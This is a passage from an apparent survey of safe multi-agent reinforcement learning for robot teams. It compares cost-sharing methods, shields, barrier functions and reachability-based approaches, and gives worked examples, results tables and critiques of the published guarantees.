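where $N$ is the number of agents. With influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an increase of 2 gives three robots costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which average 2. Each robot uses its own share to update its policy, while the common multiplier still responds to the full team cost.

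The formula counts only the size of an influence, not its direction. A robot that pushes the payload away from the obstacle can therefore receive as large a share of the cost as one that pushes equally hard towards it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and note that preserving the total cost does not ensure an unbiased learning signal.

They trained each method six times on a simulated transport task in which three agents push a package past obstacles. The table shows the results with one obstacle. "Equal shares" is the better of two versions that use the running maximum but divide it equally.

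| Method | Reached the goal | Kept clear of the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, without limits | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Equal shares | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The comparison with equal shares is the most informative. Both versions avoid the obstacle in most episodes, but dividing the cost according to each agent's influence makes the team about five times as likely to reach the goal. The comparison with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian is less fair because those methods trained a separate network for each agent, while SafeDiSTL trained one network on the experience of all three agents.

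SafeDiSTL still failed in almost two thirds of the episodes and broke the safety rule in 18 per cent. With three obstacles, it reached the goal safely in only 3.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 2.2 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian, but the results varied too much between training runs to establish a difference.

In a second task, four agents had to pass through two gaps without losing their radio links. SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 43.9 per cent of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 32.8 per cent. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the links slightly more often, so SafeDiSTL's advantage came from reaching the goal more often.

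The third task was a road network in which six outer regions send traffic through a central one. The agents had to keep the number of vehicles in the centre below about 8,786. All the constrained methods in the main comparison almost eliminated overloads, but SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as MAPPO did without the limit, compared with 48 per cent for MACPO and 42 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. One version that divided the cost equally, however, completed 79 per cent, with almost as little overload. Dividing the cost by influence seems to help most when the agents have to do different things at the same time, as when one steers a payload and the others push.

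The main practical obstacle is calculating influence, which requires a simulator that can supply derivatives of the whole episode with respect to every action. These are hard to obtain when robots make and break contact with objects. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing the actions slightly and rerunning the simulation. In the transport task, an episode has 500 steps with six action values each, so this could take up to 3,000 extra simulations per episode. The trained agents don't need these calculations in operation, but the method has so far run only in simulation.

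### Dividing the slack between two robots

A method can also divide costs in advance by setting how much each agent may add in the next update. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this for two four-legged robots that carry a long object together. The robots share one cost, which counts collisions and moments when they pull in opposite directions.

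Their method applies the advantage split to this cost as well as to the reward. The second robot's contribution therefore depends on what the first one does, which is what the example with 0.4 of slack requires. If $d$ is the slack, the robots receive shares that satisfy

$$c_a + c_b = d.$$

If $d = 0.4$, the two robots' shares could be 0.2 each, or 0.3 and 0.1. Lei and colleagues argue that a robot with a larger share can make larger changes to its policy and may take the lead, while the other becomes more cautious. Without shares, the robot that updates first could use all the slack.

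The best division is unknown and changes as the robots learn. The program therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of recent divisions and then tries the division with the greatest expected improvement. It rates each division by a weighted difference between the team's reward and the team's cost. Each robot then trains with a multiplier that rises when the robot exceeds its share.

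In simulation, the robots had to pass through a gate 1.5 metres wide. The table shows the results of 30 trials for each method.

| Method | Collided | Arrived safely | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, with penalties in the reward | 90% | 10% | – |
| HAPPO, with penalties in the reward | 83% | 17% | – |
| Equal shares | 7% | 53% | 26.8 s |
| MACPO | 0% | 7% | 32.0 s |
| Optimised shares | 0% | 100% | 18.3 s |

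The average times include 35 seconds for each trial in which the robots did not arrive. The difference in arrivals between equal and optimised shares is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in safety is only two collisions against none. Even after 30 trials without a collision, the true risk could be almost 10 per cent. The result for MACPO is hard to interpret because Lei and colleagues list their version as having no independent policies, whereas the original trains one for each agent.

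In further tests, two real Go2 robots used the method to carry an object 1.2 metres long. They started side by side and moved into single file to pass through a gate 1.2 metres wide. They also turned a corner in a corridor 1.3 metres wide and navigated between scattered obstacles. A motion-capture system supplied their positions. The paper describes successful runs but does not state the total number of attempts.

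The evidence supports a weaker claim than the safety guarantee Lei and colleagues describe. Their training problem leaves out the margin for policy changes that appears in their cost bound, and the multipliers enforce the shares only approximately. The method also covers only two robots. With ten, the program would have to search over nine independent shares instead of one.

### One team limit or many individual ones

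A team can train with a single limit on its joint cost instead of dividing the slack among its agents. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) compared this with separate limits. An agent with its own limit cannot use what the others leave unused, as with the fixed shares of the power cable. A team limit avoids this problem, but its single multiplier penalises all the agents for a collision that only some of them caused.

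Cost limits also discourage exploration. Agents penalized for collisions can learn to stand still before they discover how to cooperate. A common remedy is to reward agents for choosing actions more randomly, but random actions are dangerous near obstacles. E2C, a method from Aydeniz and colleagues, instead rewards an agent for seeing something new. In its simplest form, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made a similar observation in that episode, so the first visit to a part of the map earns 1 and the fourth earns 0.25. For complex observations, the bonus depends on how much the new observation differs from similar earlier ones.

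In one set of tests, 6 to 10 simulated rovers had to gather at points of interest that each needed three or four rovers at once. E2C earned about as much reward as MAPPO without limits and had about half the collisions. As the number of rovers grew, the team limit worked better than individual limits. In two games with an opponent, the two kinds of limit worked about equally well, but methods without the bonus did worse because their agents stayed still to avoid collisions.

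Aydeniz and colleagues also tested E2C on two of the MuJoCo tasks, where it had higher rewards and lower costs than the same algorithm without the bonus. Their cost limits were 5 for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, much looser than the original 0.2 and 5, so the results are not directly comparable with MACPO's.

Their theoretical bound for team costs does not hold in general. It adapts the one for MACPO but still includes the predicted effect of only one agent's change. Suppose only the current step matters ($\gamma = 0$), so the margin for policy changes is zero. Two robots that have always avoided a forbidden area each begin to enter it with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one enters is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, but the bound gives at most 0.3. This is the same error as in the example of simultaneous updates. A correct bound would have to add all the agents' successive contributions, as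 the method for the two walking robots does.

### Larger teams

A network built to take information about three neighbours cannot normally handle ten. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) addresses this with SS-MARL, which represents the team as a graph. The nodes are agents, obstacles and goals, and a link shows that an agent can detect an object or communicate with another agent. Each agent uses learned attention weights, like those in the task allocators described earlier, to combine the messages from its links. The combined message has the same length for any number of links, so a policy trained with a few agents can also control a larger team.

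Repeating this exchange lets information travel further. After two rounds, a robot can account for an obstacle that only its neighbour has detected. But the robots then depend on communication during operation, and a broken link can prevent a robot from receiving the warning.

SS-MARL updates agents in turn, much as MACPO does, and extends the recovery step to several costs. It combines their gradients with weights that depend on how far each cost exceeds its limit:

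$$\beta_j = \frac{e^{P_j}}{\sum_{k:\,P_k > 0} e^{P_k}} \ \text{ if } P_j > 0, \qquad \beta_j = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $P_j$ is the excess. With excesses of 2 and 1 and a third cost 0.5 below its limit, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Du and colleagues state that this step can restore a feasible policy even after several violations. That is not always possible. If lowering the first cost raises the second by the same amount, the step reduces the larger violation and makes the smaller one worse. It could also push the third cost over its limit, because a cost with zero weight has no influence on the direction.

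In a simulated navigation task with two agents and two obstacles, Du and colleagues trained policies with limits of one and six collisions per agent in each 100-step episode. The average costs settled near 0.01 and 0.06 per step, so the agents used roughly all the collisions they were allowed.

Like the per-robot risks discussed earlier, these individual limits add up as the team grows. If each collision between two agents counts once against each, a limit of one per agent allows an average of one collision per episode in a team of two and 50 in a team of 100.

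## Blocking unsafe joint actions with a shield

A shield checks the robots' actions before they carry them out and blocks any that could lead to a violation. Cost limits, by contrast, affect what a team learns, so a team that has learned badly can still collide. The shield's guarantee holds regardless of training, but it relies on a model of the environment.

Researchers first used shields with single learners. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended them to teams.

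### Computing a shield

The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, for example $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$, and a program translates it into an automaton of the kind described earlier. The designer also supplies a finite-state model that lists the states that may follow each joint action. The program combines the automaton and the model, so that each state $x$ records both the robots' situation and the automaton's current state.

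The program then treats safety as a game in which the environment always picks the worst possible outcome. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states without a violation and repeatedly deletes those from which no joint action is certain to stay in the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{x \in W_k : \text{some joint action } \mathbf{a} \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(x, \mathbf{a}) \subseteq W_k\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Post}(x, \mathbf{a})$ is the set of states that may follow. The deletions eventually stop because there are finitely many states. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, and the shield allows only joint actions that are certain to keep the team in it. Every state in $W$ has at least one such action, so a team that starts in $W$ can stay there forever.

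Suppose two robots drive towards each other at one cell per step, and a robot that brakes rolls on for one more cell. If there is at most one free cell between them, they will collide whatever they do, so the program deletes these states. With two free cells, they can both brake and stop face to face. If either drives on, they will collide in the following step even if both brake then. The shield therefore allows only "brake, brake". A check that looked only one step ahead would have let both drive on.

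### One correction in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of a six-cell corridor with a blue robot in cell 3 and an orange one in cell 4. Each robot can move left, move right or stay, and can stop immediately. The rule forbids them to share a cell or swap places. The model records only the distance between the robots, which has 11 possible values, instead of their 36 joint positions.

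Blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left. This would put both in cell 3, so the shield replaces (stay, left) with (stay, stay). The robots carry out the corrected action and receive the reward for it. Orange also receives a penalty of 1 because the shield changed its action.

To interfere as little as possible, the shield replaces only unsafe joint actions and changes as few robots' actions as it can. Sometimes more than one correction meets these conditions. The shield could also have chosen (left, left), in which blue backs away and orange advances. That too changes only one action, but it gives orange the right of way and blue the penalty.

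### What the model has to get right

The game covers every possible outcome, regardless of its probability, so a shield's model must include a wheel slip but does not have to specify how often it happens. Including an outcome that never happens makes the shield stricter than necessary, while the guarantee fails if the model omits one that does happen. For example, the shield in the corridor lets orange move left when one free cell separates the robots, but that move can cause a collision if orange can slide two cells on a wet floor.

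The guarantee also assumes that sensors measure the state correctly and that the rule covers the relevant harm. For example, a rule against robots sharing a cell does not prevent a robot from dropping a pallet on someone.

The model can be much simpler than one for planning. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could be enough to build a search-and-rescue team's model. But *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) warns that coarse models can make shields too conservative. For instance, if each cell in the model is 5 metres wide, a rule against sharing a cell keeps two robots from using the same 5 metres of an aisle even when there is room for both.

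### The cost of one shield for the whole team

Four robots on a 10 by 10 grid have $100^4$, or 100 million, joint positions. If each robot has five moves, there are 625 joint actions, so the program may have to check 62.5 billion combinations of positions and actions. Each additional robot multiplies this number by 500. On their grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots. A central shield also needs every robot's proposed action at every step, so it depends on fast and reliable communication.

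Their alternative is factored shielding, which divides the space into blocks, each with its own shield. If the 10 by 10 grid is divided into four blocks of 25 cells, a robot is either in one of a block's cells or outside it, so each shield distinguishes 26 possible positions per robot. A shield that handles at most two robots covers $26^2 = 676$ joint positions, but one that allows for all four robots being in the block at once covers $26^4 = 456{,}976$. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the method saves little unless very few agents ever meet.

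Borders between blocks also cause delays. A robot can cross only if the shields of both blocks allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is. If one robot is about to leave a block and another tries to move into its cell, the shield makes the second robot wait, because the first may still be refused entry to the next block.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs with two robots on four maps. The robots learned with CQ-learning, a method in which agents take others into account only where conflicts arise. The table shows the average number of steps to reach the targets.

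| Map | Best possible | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

There were no collisions with either kind of shield, compared with averages of 0.2 to 0.9 without one. The central shield also led to shorter routes on three of the four maps, possibly because unsafe actions had been disrupting learning. The factored shields were slightly slower than the central one on every map.

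Factored shields also prevented all collisions in two navigation tasks with four robots over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. In the second task, however, the unshielded robots earned more reward.

### Shields that merge and split

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid fixed borders by letting the shields move with the robots. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next $k$ steps. When robots come close, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, and this shield splits again when the robots move apart. If the whole team gathers in one place, the shields merge into a central shield with all its drawbacks.

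In a simulated task in which robots spread out to their targets, shielded teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots had no collisions. Teams trained by the same method with a collision penalty instead of a shield averaged 1.3, 10.0 and 38.2 collisions, and earned less reward. Teams using barrier functions, which the next section explains, also had no collisions, but with 8 and 12 robots they earned less reward than the shielded teams.

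Looking only $k$ steps ahead weakens the safety guarantee. If a robot needs four steps to stop and its shield looks three steps ahead, the shield can approve a move that makes a collision in the fourth step unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues argue that computing new shields along the way keeps the team safe, but, as Brorholt and colleagues also point out, a new shield cannot help if the team has already left the winning region.

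### Relying on promises

Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent, using only what that agent can observe, so the shields need no communication during operation. However, an agent often cannot stay safe if the others may take any action.

In the paper's main example, cars drive in a line, and each must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres from the car in front. Cars that collide are damaged and come to a stop. A car in the middle cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and once damaged it cannot control its distance from the car in front. So no shield can keep the middle car safe if the car behind may do anything.

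The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield can rely on guarantees that other agents' shields enforce. The rearmost car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee without any assumptions that the car will not hit the second car. The second car's shield relies on that guarantee and in turn guarantees that the second car will not hit the third, and so on up the line.

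The order matters because circular guarantees can hold even when the robots act unsafely. Suppose robot 1 guarantees that it will stay out of a junction if robot 2 does, and robot 2 guarantees that it will stay out if robot 1 does. If both drive in, neither has violated its guarantee. In symbols, with $G_i$ for "robot $i$ stays out", $G_2 \rightarrow G_1$ and $G_1 \rightarrow G_2$ are both true when $G_1$ and $G_2$ are both false. In an acyclic order, robot 1 guarantees $G_1$ unconditionally, which together with $G_1 \rightarrow G_2$ proves $G_2$.

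Separate shields took much less time to compute than a central one. For three cars and a maximum distance of 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. A single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

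They then trained the nine cars one after another, from front to back, because each car's situation depends only on the cars ahead. They scored the policies by the total distance between cars, where lower is better. The shielded cars scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. The best policy from unshielded MAPPO scored 16,854 by keeping the cars very close together, which risked a crash.

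The second test was a resource problem. Ten chemical production units, each with a tank, passed material to one another and finally to two consumers. No tank was allowed to overflow, and the last two units were not allowed to run dry. Unit 9 could not guarantee on its own that it would not run dry, because its outside supplier could not cover the highest demand. The units further up the chain therefore also had to guarantee that they would never run dry, starting with three whose guarantees did not depend on other units. Computing the shields took less than a second. Training the shielded units one by one gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a shielded central policy and 291 for unshielded MAPPO.

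In both tests, the researchers wrote the promises by hand. They call finding good ones "an art".

### Making circular promises safe

Some teams need agents to make promises to each other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows this by checking a set of promises, called a contract, all at once. All the promises hold at the start, and the program then looks for a list of allowed actions for each agent such that every promise still holds after the next step, whatever combination the agents choose. If it can always find such lists, no agent can be the first to break its promise, so no other agent is ever excused from keeping its own.

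Suppose two robots can each wait or drive to a charger that has room for one, and the only unsafe joint action is for both to go. If each robot's allowed actions must be safe whatever the other does, neither robot may ever go. If robot 2 commits to waiting, robot 1 can be allowed both options. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, an earlier method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) starts with one safe joint action and adds options for each agent as long as every combination remains safe. In the charger example, this also gives one robot both options, but which robot gets them depends on the order in which options are added, not on the reward.

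Adalat and colleagues instead prepare a library of safe contracts and let the team try them during training. The team switches contracts only between episodes and increasingly uses those that yield the most reward. It can learn the best safe policy if at least one contract in the library allows it, but training isn't guaranteed to find that policy.

They tested this on six benchmarks. In three of them, including a warehouse, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. In one of these three, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third passes through. The rule is that the third robot must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the other two may leave their plates at any time, the third can never safely enter a doorway. A contract requires them to stay on their plates until the third robot arrives.

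The search accepted 22 of 12,001 contracts for a line of cars, 337 of 4,097 for a railway and 16 of 1,369 for the warehouse. Where ordinary independent shields existed, the contracts led to higher rewards than those shields did, close to the rewards of a shielded central policy.

With contracts, agents don't need to communicate at every step, but checking the contracts still gets harder as the team grows, because the program checks them on the joint states of the whole team and adds states to track each promise. The standard versions of the six benchmarks have only two or three learning agents. The separate shields by Brorholt and colleagues scale much better, but they need promises with an acyclic order.

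### When robots cannot see one another

A shield for one robot must also work using only what that robot can observe. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each robot a shield that tracks every situation consistent with the robot's observations so far. The shield allows only actions that are safe in all of these situations, and it fails if no such action exists.

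They tested two versions on 4 by 4 grids with nine obstacles, where robots chose randomly among the allowed moves. The cautious version often kept robots in place, while the permissive one used the robots' observations to allow more moves.

| Robots | Cells visible in each direction | Cautious: all arrived | Permissive: all arrived | Permissive: shield failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
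| 2 | 1 | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Neither version allowed a collision, whereas unshielded pairs collided in 73 per cent of runs and unshielded groups of three in 97 per cent. But when a real robot's shield fails, the robot still has to act, and no action is certain to be safe.

### Objections to shields

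A shield needs a model, and if nobody can write one, it may be possible to learn it. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on 300,000 simulated runs to predict the robots' next positions and built shields from its predictions. With up to eight robots, more than 90 per cent of steps were free of collisions. This beat the unshielded baselines, but at 90 per cent a team would still have a collision in one step out of ten. Prediction errors may not be the only cause of the collisions, because the researchers had also removed the robots' brakes for this test. They acknowledge that prediction errors can undermine the shield's guarantee.

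Another response is to give up absolute safety. On a slippery floor, every move may carry some risk, so a shield that blocked all risk would leave no options. A probabilistic shield instead uses the model to estimate the risk of each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a single agent that must cross slippery tiles without sliding into lava. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic guarantees for teams to future work. Even small risks at each step would add up across the team and over a mission, as in the earlier examples.

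**Corrections can distort learning.** Suppose orange proposes "left", the shield makes it stay, and the algorithm records the result as the outcome of "left". Orange then learns that "left" is as good as staying. The penalty for corrected actions is meant to prevent this. The problem doesn't arise if each agent gets a list of allowed actions before it chooses, because it then carries out the action it chose. Yang and Yoshida use this approach, as do Adalat and colleagues.

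ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that learning still converged with their shields, but they have no general proof that it will. Using a larger penalty for collisions instead of a shield did worse in their tests. With independent learners, the penalty did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps the robots stopped trying to reach their targets.

**A team may depend on its shield.** With a reliable shield, robots never collide during training. Orange could propose "left" at every step, lose 1 point each time and never crash, but without the shield it would drive into blue. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did not remove the shield after training in any of their experiments, so their results do not show how safe the policies are without it.

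The simplest answer is to leave the shield on, since most of the computation is done in advance. This is harder with a central shield than with separate ones, because a central shield stops working if communication fails. But the shield doesn't have to be present during training. In a test by Yang and Yoshida with two robots on a 3 by 3 grid, adding the permissive shield to a finished policy worked about as well as training with it. Both prevented all collisions and had the highest arrival rates. Training without the shield would still cause collisions, so it is better done in a simulator than in a real warehouse.

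## Barrier functions and safe sets

A shield picks from a finite list of actions, but a robot's speed can take any value in a range. Barrier functions suit such continuous states and actions. A barrier function $h$ is zero or positive in every state of a chosen safe set and negative outside it, and the robots must act so that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive multiple set by the designer. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero and may not fall at all, so a team that starts in the set and always meets the condition never leaves it.

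### Two robots on a line

Suppose two robots face each other on a line and must stay at least 1 metre apart. If $D$ is the distance between them, $h = D - 1$ is a barrier function. At 2 metres, $h = 1$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the gap may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. At 1.5 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. Robots that start 2 metres apart and always close the gap at the limit are 1.37 metres apart after one second and 1.05 after three, and they never reach 1 metre.

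The condition limits the sum of the two robots' speeds, so they must divide that limit between them. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) tests one method in which each robot gets half of the limit. When they are 2 metres apart, each may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second without knowing what the other is doing.

This fails if one robot takes more than its half. Suppose robot 1 drives at a constant 1 metre per second, the full closing speed allowed for the pair, while robot 2 still uses its own half. The gap at first shrinks at 1.5 metres per second, and the robots break the 1-metre limit after about 0.8 seconds, even though robot 2 has followed its rule throughout.

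### Changing an action as little as possible

A learned policy can propose actions without regard to the barrier condition if a filter corrects them. For proposals $u_i^{\text{prop}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_i \|u_i - u_i^{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h \ \text{ for every barrier function},$$

and keeps each action within the range of the motors. For many robots, $\dot h$ is linear in the actions, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

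Suppose the robots are 2 metres apart and propose moving towards each other at 1.2 and 0.4 metres per second. Their combined speed of 1.6 exceeds the limit of 1.0 at that distance, so the filter reduces each speed by 0.3, to 0.9 and 0.1. It would not change proposals of 0.7 and 0.2, because they total only 0.9. If each robot instead had a separate filter enforcing half the limit, robot 1 would be slowed to 0.5 in both cases.

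The joint filter leaves less room unused, but it requires every robot's proposed action. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) points out that such a filter is not distributed, because the constraint on one agent's action depends on another agent's action. The robots on the shared power cable faced the same choice between fixed shares and coordination.

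### Robots that need time to brake

The function $h = D - 1$ works only for robots that can change speed instantly. If robots need time to brake, as in the earlier braking example, their barrier function must include their speeds. For two robots that meet head-on, a hand-written function that Zhang and colleagues tested becomes

$$h = \sqrt{4a\,(D - d_{\min})} - v,$$

where $a$ is the braking rate of each robot, $d_{\min}$ the smallest permitted distance and $v$ the closing speed. With the values from that example, $a = 1$, $d_{\min} = 0.5$ and $v = 4$, it reaches zero at 4.5 metres, exactly where the robots must start to brake. At 3 metres it is already negative, at about $-0.84$.

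Even this function can leave the filter without a solution. If two robots rush towards a third from opposite sides, the third may have to accelerate away from both, which is impossible. One remedy is to brake as hard as possible whenever the filter finds no solution. In simulation, this kept almost all robots from colliding, but many did not reach their goals.

### Learning a barrier function with a graph network

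Writing $h$ by hand gets harder for drones that tilt and turn, and for large teams. *GCBF+* trains a graph network to compute $h$ for each robot from what that robot detects within its sensing radius. A second graph network serves as the policy. Both use attention to handle any number of neighbours, as SS-MARL does. In the experiments, a neighbour's weight fell to zero as the neighbour approached the edge of the sensing radius, so $h$ did not jump when a robot came into range.

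Training repeats three steps with eight robots in a simulator:

1. The current policy runs, and the program labels the states. A state with a collision is unsafe, and one followed by a set number of collision-free steps is safe. The rest get no label, because a collision may already be unavoidable there.
2. The barrier network learns to give safe states a value of at least 0.02 and unsafe states at most $-0.02$, and to meet the barrier condition with the same margin. A safe state with $h = -0.1$ therefore adds a penalty of 0.12.
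3. A central filter uses the current $h$ to correct a simple controller that heads straight for the goal. The policy learns to imitate the corrected actions.

During operation, each robot runs the policy on its own observations without the central filter, so nothing checks whether the policy has imitated the filter correctly.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a team of any size stays safe for all future time if $h$ meets the barrier condition for every robot in every state, its safe set contains no collisions, and the robots start inside that set. The earlier version of the method had a proof only for a fixed team size.

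Training lowers penalties on sampled states, but the network may be wrong between them, so training doesn't establish the first of these conditions. The network's slope matters as well as its value. Suppose a learned function correctly gives 1 when the two robots on the line are 2 metres apart, but falls only half as fast as the true one as they approach each other. The condition then allows them to close at 2 metres per second instead of 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying the trained networks is difficult, if not impossible.

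The safety labels are approximate too. For all but the simplest robots, "safe" means no collision in the next 32 steps of 0.03 seconds, or about one second. Looking only four steps ahead lowered the safety rate.

### How safe the learned policies were

Zhang and colleagues increased the team from 8 to 1,024 robots in the same area without retraining. They compared GCBF+ with hand-written barrier functions, an earlier version of GCBF+, a controller that predicts its neighbours' movements, and InforMARL, a variant of MAPPO with graph networks and a penalty for collisions. Each result is an average over 96 simulations.

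GCBF+ had the best safety rates in the most crowded tests. For simulated Crazyflie drones, the share that reached their goals without colliding was 45 per cent higher than with InforMARL. Hand-written functions with $\alpha = 0.1$ were about as safe as GCBF+ but made the robots so cautious that many never reached their goals. With $\alpha = 1$, they required more than the motors could deliver, which made the robots less safe. In separate tests with up to 128 obstacles, GCBF+ had success rates above 98 per cent for teams of 256 and 1,024, although these robots had simpler, linear dynamics and more space.

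The safety rate is the percentage of robots that avoid collisions throughout a mission. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of over 80 per cent for teams of more than 1,000 robots. At exactly 80 per cent, about 205 of 1,024 robots would collide at some point, so a mission without any collision would be very unlikely.

The GCBF+ paper also claims that its method avoids the usual trade-off between safety and performance. But as the area became more crowded, a smaller share of GCBF+ robots reached their goals, while the share stayed near 100 per cent for InforMARL and the predictive controller. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 also reduced arrivals, and setting it to 100 reduced safety.

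### Decisions in steps

A computer chooses an action and holds it until the next decision, whereas the barrier condition applies at every instant. If the two robots on the line are 2 metres apart and hold a closing speed of 1 metre per second for 1.5 seconds, they end up half a metre apart. The discrete form of the condition accounts for the whole step:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

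For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $h$ may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025), by several of the GCBF+ researchers, relies on the theorem that a policy that always meets such a condition keeps the team in the safe set.

This condition is harder to use in a filter because $h$ may no longer depend linearly on the action over a whole step. For instance, the distance between two robots after a sideways move involves a square root. The filter also needs a policy to correct, and the paper does not assume that a good one exists.

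The method, DGPPO for short, therefore learns the policy and the barrier function together by trial and error, without a model of the dynamics. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, write that when the task and safety conflict, DGPPO removes from the task gradient any part that points along the safety gradient. If the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the task gradient is $(-2, 3)$, only $(0, 3)$ remains, so a small step for the task leaves safety unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that hand-set schedules still control the penalty weights and tend to make robots too cautious in dense surroundings. As with GCBF+, the theorem covers policies that meet the condition everywhere, which training on samples cannot ensure.

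### States that lead inevitably to a violation

Reachability analysis looks for a controlled invariant set, a set of safe states that the team can always stay in. It works from the states themselves instead of the rate at which a barrier function's value falls. The set is like a shield's winning region. Li and Azizan (2024) learn one for a team in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*.

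They measure the safety of a state by the worst discounted margin on the path that follows:

$$V_h(x) = \min_t\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, m(x_t),$$

where $m$ is the distance to the limit, negative after a violation, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. Take the two robots that are 3 metres apart and closing at 4 metres per second. If both brake fully, they are 1.25 metres apart after half a second and touch after one second. With steps of half a second, their margins are 2.5, 0.75 and $-0.5$ metres. For $\gamma_h = 0.9$, the lowest discounted margin is $0.9^3 \times (-0.5) \approx -0.36$. The negative value exposes a state that still looks safe.

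Each agent learns a safety policy that maximises only $V_h$ and a task policy that maximises the reward. The task policy is limited to actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. Outside the known safe set, it copies the safety policy.

The agents update one at a time, so four robots with five options each compare 20 actions per state instead of 625 joint actions. However, the safety policies may settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can make the team safer by changing its policy alone. Suppose two robots hold a load that is slowly sliding off a ledge. They can save it by pulling together, but if only one pulls, the load tips over at once. It is then an equilibrium for both robots to wait, and if the policies settle there, the method wrongly classifies the state as one the team cannot save.

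The task policies reach a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which the actions open to one agent depend on what the others do. No agent can stay in the safe set and raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy. For example, a charger may have room for one robot, with the team earning 1 if robot 1 charges and 3 if robot 2 does. Robot 1 charging while robot 2 waits is an equilibrium, because robot 2 cannot safely join and robot 1 would only lose reward by leaving. This is safe, but the team would earn three times as much if robot 2 charged instead.

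Li and Azizan prove convergence for finite, deterministic problems in which every agent's policy depends on the full state. They state that the results extend to more general spaces. The guarantee covers the joint state at every step.

Li and Azizan's definition of $V_h$ is fragile in practice. For a team that stays safe forever, the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero, whether the robots are a centimetre or a kilometre from the limit. A network that outputs $-0.01$ by mistake would therefore classify a safe state as unsafe. Other formulas avoid this by adding a term for the current margin. Li and Azizan omit that term for simplicity and note that their scheme also works with it.

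The practical algorithm, MADAC, uses neural networks and replaces the lists of safe actions with multipliers, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Li and Azizan tested it on simulated robots whose joints they divided among two to four agents, as in the MACPO experiments. They trained each method five times. MADAC got more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few or fewer violations. On the four-legged Ant, it got about as much reward as HASAC, which doesn't enforce the limits, and had far fewer violations. Early in training on one robot, however, MADAC violated the limits more than MACPO because it quickly learned to run too fast.

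### Choosing how much performance to give up

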